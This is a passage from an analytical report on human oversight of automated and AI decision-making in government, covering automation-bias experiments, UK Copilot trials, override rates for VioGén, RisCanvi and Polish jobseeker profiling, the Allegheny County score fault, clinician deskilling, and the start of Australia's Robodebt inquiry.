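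The useful measure for oversight is the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Officials who can't tell right advice from wrong might accept 90% of both and catch few errors, or accept 10% of both and stop most errors but also reject most correct results. Some experiments record only how often people followed the advice, which measures reliance but not this difference.

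### Three Dutch experiments on dismissing a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board, a role that parents and other volunteers can hold in real life. The board had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm and others that it came from consultants. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

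One teacher scored 4 and the other two scored 6 and 8, but one of the two higher-scoring teachers always had the worst written assessment. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score over the personnel officer's written assessment.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
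| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Dismissed the low scorer, Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Dismissed the low scorer, Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Few participants followed the score, and citizens did so at similar rates whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. In the two citizen studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). The data are therefore consistent with anything from about two percentage points less deference to the algorithm than to the consultants to about four points more.

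Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government a few weeks earlier. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal unprompted as an example of algorithm use. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. This fits the explanation, although a real difference could also go undetected in a group of this size.

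The experiments are good evidence against a large preference for algorithms over equally well-described human experts. They are weaker evidence that people catch errors, because the task had no right answer. A participant who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably have dismissed the teacher with the score of 4. The contrary evidence was also in the same table as the score, so the experiments could show whether participants deferred to the score, but not whether they would have failed to look for evidence elsewhere. In a benefits office, that evidence may be in another file or another agency's database.

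### Advice that fits a stereotype

In the second and third studies, some participants saw the low-scoring teacher under the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Of the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second study, 12.3% dismissed her when she had that name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers justify on the grounds that they registered the expected direction in advance. It was no longer significant when they excluded participants who had misread the task.

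Replacing the consultants with an algorithm did not clearly change this bias. The gap between the two names was 6.7 points with the consultants' advice and one point with the algorithm's, but the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name. They may be better trained to treat people equally. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as a panel linked to the government had invited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it more likely that the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the civil servants differed from the citizens in occupation, recruitment and survey date. If the scandal was the cause, exposing one failure can make officials better at noticing the next, but how long that lasts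 is unknown.

A larger study of professionals found no such alertness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. According to the European Commission (2025), the professionals were as likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair as one that was not. In an earlier account, the European Commission (2024) stressed that they largely ignored the advice. Both can be true if they accepted fair and unfair advice equally rarely. Either way, their review did not filter out the discriminatory recommendations.

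Human reviewers can be worse at catching a machine's mistakes than if they intervened at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. In most rounds, they then received a randomly right or wrong suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. This adviser was described as having undergone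 "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With an AI adviser, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with no background, rose to 25% partway up the scale, and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the rate rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

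The rise in switching is better established than the fall. The published equation gives 16% at a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. Few participants were real experts, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The study also counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who corrects a mistake on good advice counts the same as one who abandons a right answer, so a peak in switching is not necessarily a peak in error.

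Other factors had modest effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, the harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points, and each correct practice round lowered it by about one point.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the military here, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. But participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has less to lose by taking advice than a trained operator does. Skill also seemed to matter in the survey. With AI advice, people who failed every practice round switched answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

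The survey shows how reliance varies with knowledge and confidence among untrained people, but it doesn't measure how often trained officers would accept a wrong identification. Officers also work in organisations with their own habits, such as the preference for automatic settings that Horowitz and Kahn mention among Patriot missile crews.

### Doctors and nurses with newer systems

The Dutch and aircraft studies used scores and one-line suggestions. A language model gives reasons in fluent prose and often cites a source, which can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. On questions where a physician and the model disagreed, physicians accepted correct advice more often when they thought a cited source supported the model's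 answer (77%, up from 34%), but they also resisted incorrect advice less often (35%, down from 92%).

At these rates, supporting citations therefore lead to more correct final answers only if the model is right in more than 57% of its disagreements with physicians, assuming that one of the two is right each time. The calculation also assumes that the citations caused the difference in rates, but the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random.

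The same physicians became more accurate overall but worse at catching the model's mistakes, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would miss the decline. In the hypothetical benefits agency described earlier, reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the cases they checked, and 420 wrong decisions a month got through with steered checks. If reviewers caught 35% of the errors, 495 would get through, and if they caught 92%, 324 would.

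Researchers in Pakistan tested AI-trained physicians from June to August 2025 in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, half the physicians could consult error-free ChatGPT suggestions on six cases, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 11.6 points, although the newsletter puts it at 14. Because both groups had AI advice, the comparison shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone. The newsletter nevertheless presents the result as harm from exposure to AI.

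*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment its writers ran, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten historical intensive-care patients, with and without an AI early-warning tool. The experiment used "Joint Activity Testing", which has people and an AI system work together on cases where the system performs well, moderately and badly. Participants did 53–67% better with the tool than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

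The scale compares participants' concern for patients who had an emergency and those who did not, so a loss of about 100% means participants no longer distinguished the two. They had handled many of the same cases easily without AI. The losses come from the most misleading predictions and do not show how often such cases would occur in a hospital. Almost all the participants were students, but the researchers say years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from the AI's mistakes.

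Lung pathologists did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that they became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 harms were among those 120, as the definition implies, wrong advice did harm about 10% of the time. That is still a good result, and it measures the pathologists' skill as overseers better than the rate of harm across all observations (0.2%), which mostly reflects the quality of the software.

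People may add little to an AI's performance even when the two together do better than people alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two randomised trials in which physicians scored higher with a language model than with conventional resources, but not reliably higher than the model alone.

At least one field trial with public officials had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child-protection workers an algorithm's risk predictions as they decided which reports to investigate. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm without mechanically following the predictions. Nobody planted errors in the predictions, so the trial shows workers making good use of a fairly useful tool but is weaker evidence of how they would handle a faulty one.

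### Reliance that builds up

The Dutch participants made one decision each. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that officials might defer more after long experience with a system that usually works, as pilots do. The findings in Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) fit this warning. People who received direct answers came to rely on the AI more over time than those whose system supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to notice even obvious errors. The article reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

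Spatola also blames workplace productivity targets and time pressure. Employees who question the system can fall behind, so accepting its output becomes rational. An agency that tested its reviewers in their first week could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer held a year later.

People may check a machine's recommendations less carefully when the machine is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. Those with the worse AI spent more time and effort, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and improved with practice. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

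This evidence alone does not justify buying less accurate software. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of decisions remain wrong. If a more accurate system is wrong in 2% of cases, and its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of the errors, then 1.6% of decisions remain wrong and the public is better off. But if an update or bad data raises that system's error rate to 10% while reviewers still catch only 20%, then 8% of decisions will be wrong, twice as many as with the less accurate system.

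### Remedies for the single reviewer

Explaining a machine's output helps people catch its mistakes when the explanation makes them easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) gave people an AI's suggested route through a maze. Some explanations broke off where the route crossed a wall, and others highlighted the crossing in blue. People over-relied on the AI less when the explanation showed the mistake more clearly, although only 31 people saw these two clearest kinds.

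Few official decisions are as easy to check as a line through a wall. A benefit notice comes close if it states the income used, because an official can compare that figure with a payslip. A list of factors behind a fraud score is much harder to check, because the official would have to redo the assessment to know whether the factors justified the score.

Explanations that don't expose errors may only make a machine's advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In an experiment with nurses, adding notes on the patient's vital signs to the tool's predictions did not significantly improve the nurses' performance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, written reasoning made people more willing to accept correct suggestions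 and less willing to reject incorrect ones. Citations had both effects on physicians.

A second remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. This ensures that someone looks at the case, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance, but reviewers may still abandon their own judgment once they see the advice. The aircraft participants always answered first and still switched their answers in nearly a quarter of the rounds with advice. Physicians who had reached the right diagnosis unaided often gave it up when the model cited a source. Deciding first also removes much of the time saving that may have led an agency to buy the software. But it leaves a record of the official's initial view, so an auditor can count how often officials changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

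General training about AI seems insufficient on its own to help people catch its mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had received such training and still did worse with faulty suggestions, though the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped. The aircraft survey suggests that a short course might even increase reliance if it makes people familiar with AI without helping them understand it much. This is inferred from comparing different people, since nobody in the survey received training in AI.

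Practice on known errors has a better rationale. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations deliberately impair an AI system's output and see whether users follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. An agency could slip altered recommendations into a caseworker's queue and withdraw them before they affected a claimant. The paper offers this as a way to measure over-reliance, which would not necessarily reduce it. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters gives some indirect evidence that practice helps, since those who worked with flawed recommendations became better at handling them.

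Case-specific warnings can also help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light directs attention to doubtful advice, so physicians don't have to check everything equally closely. It will fail when the other models make the same mistake as the first, and reviewers who learn to trust a green light could over-rely on it too.

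### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because the tasks differed. The Dutch participants could immediately see that the score conflicted with the assessment, and most overrode the score. The nurses had to weigh a prediction against a patient's vital signs, and the prediction changed how they judged the patient. Officials are likely to catch more mistakes when they can check a single fact than when they must form an overall impression.

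Time pressure makes people less likely to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people under heavy mental load were especially prone to skip independent checks. The aircraft survey cannot isolate the effect of time pressure because it shortened the time and made the pictures harder at once.

How often a machine errs also affects how well people catch its mistakes. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspecting products for faults showed little over-reliance, possibly because their AI was wrong so often. In the Pakistan experiment, half of the suggestions in the faulty group were wrong. The hypothetical agency's software is wrong in 1.5% of cases, so a reviewer checking files at random would see one error in about 67 files and may go days without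 a reason to doubt the software. Experiments in which the machine errs often may therefore overestimate how well officials catch rare errors.

Higher stakes could make people either more or less likely to check a machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, but their own participants and the Dutch ones risked nothing. A child-protection worker knows that a child may be hurt if she is wrong, which gives her a reason to check. It may also give her a reason to follow the score, because she can then point to it if the case goes badly.

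That second motive comes from the extra effort of disagreeing, which most of these experiments leave out. In the Dutch task, participants had to dismiss somebody either way, and rejecting the score took no more effort than following it. But when an official must justify each override in writing, accepting the output is easier. An agency could measure how much this matters by planting known errors in the output sent to two groups of offices, one that requires written reasons only for overrides and one that also requires them for a random sample of acceptances.

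## Measurements of AI systems in use in civil administration

Governments that put AI into daily use usually publish how much time or money it saved, and most of these figures are users' own estimates. They publish much less about how often the AI was wrong and whether anyone noticed.

### Time saved, by users' own account

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 British government organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant that drafts, summarises and searches inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. The trial had no comparison group, and the figure comes from a survey near its end. Respondents chose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes"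 to "more than an hour". Analysts used the middle of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes.

The survey drew 7,115 responses, and respondents seem to have been keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about nine minutes. The true figure was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

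The Government Digital Service cautioned that the savings were self-reported and that readers should consider them alongside research on how reliable such figures are. *AI in Government* (2025), the ministerial statement that announced the findings to Parliament, called the methodology "robust".

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and also studied its own 1,000 licence holders more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked them to keep a diary for a week in November 2024 and received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if users threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot.

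That correction makes a large difference for some tasks. Generating an image appeared to save an hour and a half, but after the correction it took half an hour longer than working without AI. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, while the saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The corrected savings, weighted by how often each kind of task appeared, come to about two hours per diary over the week, or roughly 25 minutes a working day. This is close to the cross-government average, so the crude ranges in that survey probably did not distort it much. Both estimates depend on people's guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

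The department tested those guesses by watching six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks. An analyst then marked each piece of work out of 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
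| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The diarists believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the observed users were slower at it and made more mistakes. The observed users made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate, a problem that a survey about time alone would have missed. The observations covered eleven people, so differences in skill could explain much of these results, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries.

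The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, although it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the saved time on lunchtime walks and others on policy work.

### Comparing users with non-users

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users at the Department for Work and Pensions 19 minutes a day. The department asked 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without how long they spent on eight routine tasks, then adjusted for differences between the groups such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI.

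The 19-minute average is hard to compare with the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial because it is an average over eight tasks. The savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) can therefore both exceed it. Saving 19 minutes on each of the eight tasks would add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said that they saved more than one hour. The estimate is better evidence that users saved time than of how much time they saved.

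The Copilot users may also have differed from the comparison group before the trial. Staff volunteered for licences or were nominated by their peers, and the department took no measurements beforehand. Someone who gets through email quickly and likes new software would have looked efficient without Copilot. The department acknowledges these problems, along with people's tendency to give agreeable answers. Allocating the licences by lottery would have removed most of the selection problem with little extra effort, because the department was already rationing them.

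British officials who write software reported the biggest time savings. *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) puts the average reported saving at 56 minutes per working day, or 28 working days a year. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's report warned that respondents might have counted the same minutes under more than one task or been too optimistic. It still concluded that the tools can increase productivity.

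All this evidence is also somewhat old. The Copilot trials began in autumn 2024, and the models behind such assistants have improved a great deal since. Official evaluation is slow. The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of an assistant it had built itself, and the department's successor published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) in September of that year, eighteen months after the trial ended.

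### What users did with the output

In the business department's diaries, users reported spending less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting summaries. They reported spending more time for 30% of slide decks. Less checking is harmless if the drafts are better than what people write themselves. It is riskier for meeting summaries, because a colleague who missed the meeting has nothing to compare the summary with.

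Of the diarists, 22% said Copilot had at some point presented false or misleading information as fact, 43% said it had not, and most of the others were unsure or did not answer. The diarists could report only the falsehoods they recognised. Some of the 43% may have used Copilot only to polish their own emails, where there is little to invent, and others may have passed on a falsehood without knowing it.

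Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions said in interviews that they routinely reviewed and edited its output because they felt responsible for the final document. A few spent so long checking that they wondered whether doing the work by hand would have been quicker. Such checking is what an overseer should do, but it would make the tool look worse in a survey of time saved.

### Probation notes, child maintenance and fraud

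The pensions department gave no licences to jobcentre staff during its trial, so its results cover only people at head office. Frontline tools are more closely tied to decisions about citizens. In early 2026 the British probation service gave all its officers Justice Transcribe, which turns their meetings with people on probation into notes. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* reports a forecast by the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service that the tool will save around 450,000 hours a year. Officers also said they thought their notes and conversations were better because they no longer had to write while listening. An error in a note could affect a later decision about the person, so the tool's error rate matters at least as much as the time it saves.

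The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a machine-learning model that identifies child-maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees. Arrears avoided are a better measure than time saved, because the policy exists to get maintenance paid. But nobody can observe whether a case would have gone into arrears without the intervention, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the department knows what happens to similar cases when no caseworker steps in.

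Official fraud figures have the same weakness, and they usually include savings that didn't come from AI. In October 2024 the US Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in a year, up from $652.7 million the year before. It credited machine learning with $1 billion of this, recovered by identifying check fraud faster. Most of the rest came from other improvements in how it screened and prioritised payments. The UK government announced a total of £480 million for the year from April 2024, more than a third of it connected with the pandemic. That total covers all its anti-fraud work, so it doesn't show how much machine learning contributed.

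Neither government compared its total with that of a comparison group. Recoveries can rise because detection improves, because there is more fraud, or because more staff are investigating it. The totals also exclude the number of honest people whose payments were held up, which is the number that matters for oversight. An agency could obtain both the comparison and this number by investigating a random sample of payments as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

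### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, or send someone to investigate. The worker hears the caller's account and can look up the family in county records, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of items, too many to weigh systematically during a call. The county therefore introduced a tool that condenses them into one score for the risk that the child will come to harm in the following months. County guidelines strongly encourage workers to screen in the cases with the highest scores.

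While the tool was in use, some of the model's input data were miscalculated, so for some calls the screen showed a higher or lower score than the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault to compare the score the worker had seen for each call with the correct score, which they could calculate afterwards.

This created a natural experiment. Suppose two calls both show a high score, but the correct data would have given one of them a low score. The worker sees the same number and works under the same guidelines both times. Workers who relied only on the score would screen in both kinds of call equally often, so if they screen in the wrongly scored calls less often, they must be using something besides the score.

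Workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is stronger evidence about officials than most of the laboratory work, because the workers did not know that anyone would study the fault, and it would have been unethical to plant errors in real children's cases to test the same thing.

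The workers had two advantages that many officials lack. They knew what the caller had told them, which was not in the model, and could open the records behind the score. At least some had also learned to judge a case without a score, because the hotline had screened calls before it had one. An official who sees only a score, or who has never worked without one, may do much worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced from correct data, but the model can misjudge a family even then. The study therefore shows that workers resisted a malfunction, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a bias the designers had built into a model working as intended.

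Rejecting wrong scores one at a time is not the same as finding the fault behind them, although a county could treat clusters of overrides as a warning if it monitored for them.

### Override rates from Spain and Poland

Few governments have had a fault that researchers could study so easily. Arguments about human oversight instead cite override rates, and three low ones come up regularly.

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers kept the tool's rating in 95% of cases, according to the usually quoted figure, which comes from an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk of reoffending, and press reports from 2021 say that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of cases. From 2014 to 2019, Poland ran a system that sorted unemployed people into three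 profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

These override rates alone can't establish that officials rubber-stamp whatever the machine produces, though people often cite them as proof and may be right about some of the three. A low rate could mean that the tool is accurate, that staff have stopped checking, or that they see the errors but face consequences for disagreeing. Rules can also lower the rate. Spanish officers could raise VioGén's rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought a rating too high could not record that disagreement as an override. In Poland, explanations for the low rate included clerks' lack of time and their fear of how supervisors would react.

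Three hypothetical offices show how little the rate reveals. Each handles 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and in each the staff override 50.

| | Accurate tool, alert staff | Poor tool, staff who can't tell | Poor tool, costly disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| Right outputs overridden | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
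| Share of wrong outputs caught | 88% | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 230 | 150 |

The alert staff halve the number of errors. The staff who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones override both at the same rate, and because most outputs are right, they increase the number of errors from 200 to 230. In the office where disagreement is discouraged, staff override only when they are certain, so every override is correct, but three-quarters of the errors remain.

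An agency therefore has to measure how often staff override right outputs and how often they override wrong ones, which requires rechecking cases that staff accepted. In a random sample of 100 accepted outputs, reviewers would on average find fewer than one error in the office with the accurate tool, 20 in the office where staff can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, and 16 in the office where overriding is discouraged. The sample distinguishes the accurate tool from the poor ones, but it barely distinguishes the two offices with poor tools from each other. To do that, the agency must also review the overrides. Four out of five are mistaken where staff can't tell right from wrong outputs, and none are where overriding is discouraged. Staff in the first office need better information or training, while those in the second mainly need permission to override.

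A low override rate can be evidence of weak review if there is an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Officials can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they override. Even if every Polish override was correct, the clerks could have caught at least half of the errors only if the profiles were wrong in no more than about 1.2% of cases. The same reasoning gives a limit of 6.4% for RisCanvi and 10% for VioGén. An error rate of 1.2% would be remarkably low for a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups, so the Polish override rate is fairly strong evidence of weak review. The rates for the two Spanish systems are much more ambiguous.

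A high rate is no more reassuring without the same split, since an agency that rewarded overrides would soon get more of them.

### Losing the skill to check

The Allegheny workers could resist wrong scores partly because they knew how to judge a call. It is harder to establish whether officials keep such knowledge after years of using a tool, and the evidence from civil administration so far consists mostly of worries rather than measurements. More than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed to the Australian government's evaluation of Copilot. One comment in *Evaluation findings* expresses the reasonable fear that Copilot "could cause myself and colleagues to lack deep knowledge of topics".

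The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The doctors used it in some examinations and not in others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked only at examinations without AI. It compared the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

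Before doctors began using the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, and several things besides lost skill could explain some of the fall. The patients before and after were different people. The centres may have been busier in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors find less. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI to show whether detection would have dropped anyway. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and looked less actively when it was off. Patients examined without the AI would be affected in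 the same way under either explanation. But if the cause was habit, a few weeks without AI might restore the doctors' performance, whereas lost skill would take retraining.

The Polish result may overstate the danger for a benefits office. Spotting a growth in a moving image takes constant visual attention, which may fade faster than knowledge of benefit law. A caseworker can also stop to look up a rule, which a doctor can't do in the middle of an examination.

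Other differences suggest that agency staff could lose more skill than the doctors did. The doctors still did many examinations without AI, so they kept practising. An agency that automates a whole class of claims leaves its staff with no ordinary cases to practise on, and it may stop training new people to decide them. Staff turnover makes this worse, because recruits who have only worked with the software have no earlier skill to recover.

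Endoscopy centres also had data showing the doctors' decline, because they routinely track how often each doctor finds adenomas as a standard measure of quality. Few benefits offices measure how accurately staff decide claims unaided, and once the software is running it is too late to collect a baseline.

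## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong for years

Official inquiries can obtain emails, legal advice and discarded drafts that show when officials first knew a system was wrong and why they kept using it. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have documented this for three systems that demanded money from people who did not owe it: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare allowance, and MiDAS, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud. In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers identified the problem years before anyone stopped it.

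### How Robodebt turned annual pay into a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings themselves. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, checked these reports against annual pay data from the tax office. It divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the earnings reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department asked the person to prove that she had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if she failed to.

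Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. The software averages her annual pay of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$13,000 of undeclared earnings while she was on benefit. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have been overpaid A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

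Her neighbour also earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, but he claims the benefit in those same fortnights and reports no earnings. His annual pay is also A$26,000, so he gets the same demand for A$5,200, although he owes all A$7,800 he received. The debt depends entirely on when the money came in, which the annual total does not show.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay. Many welfare recipients have irregular pay, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into Robodebt explains on the blog Austaxpolicy. Before the scheme, officials rarely used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* from the inquiry.

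According to the University of Sydney (2023), the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people, at a cost to revenue of A$1.751 billion. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

### Warnings that began before the scheme did

The department's compliance branch proposed the scheme in June 2014, under pressure to find savings. In its paper, the branch claimed that the law was no barrier, citing a section that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Later that year the department compared averaged debts with those staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. Some differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so 95% is not the share of false debts. But the department knew before the launch that averaging rarely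 matched a proper calculation.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. When the objection did reach that department in January 2015, officials responded by deleting the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief to the minister. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee in March also left out averaging, and assured ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income. The committee approved it.

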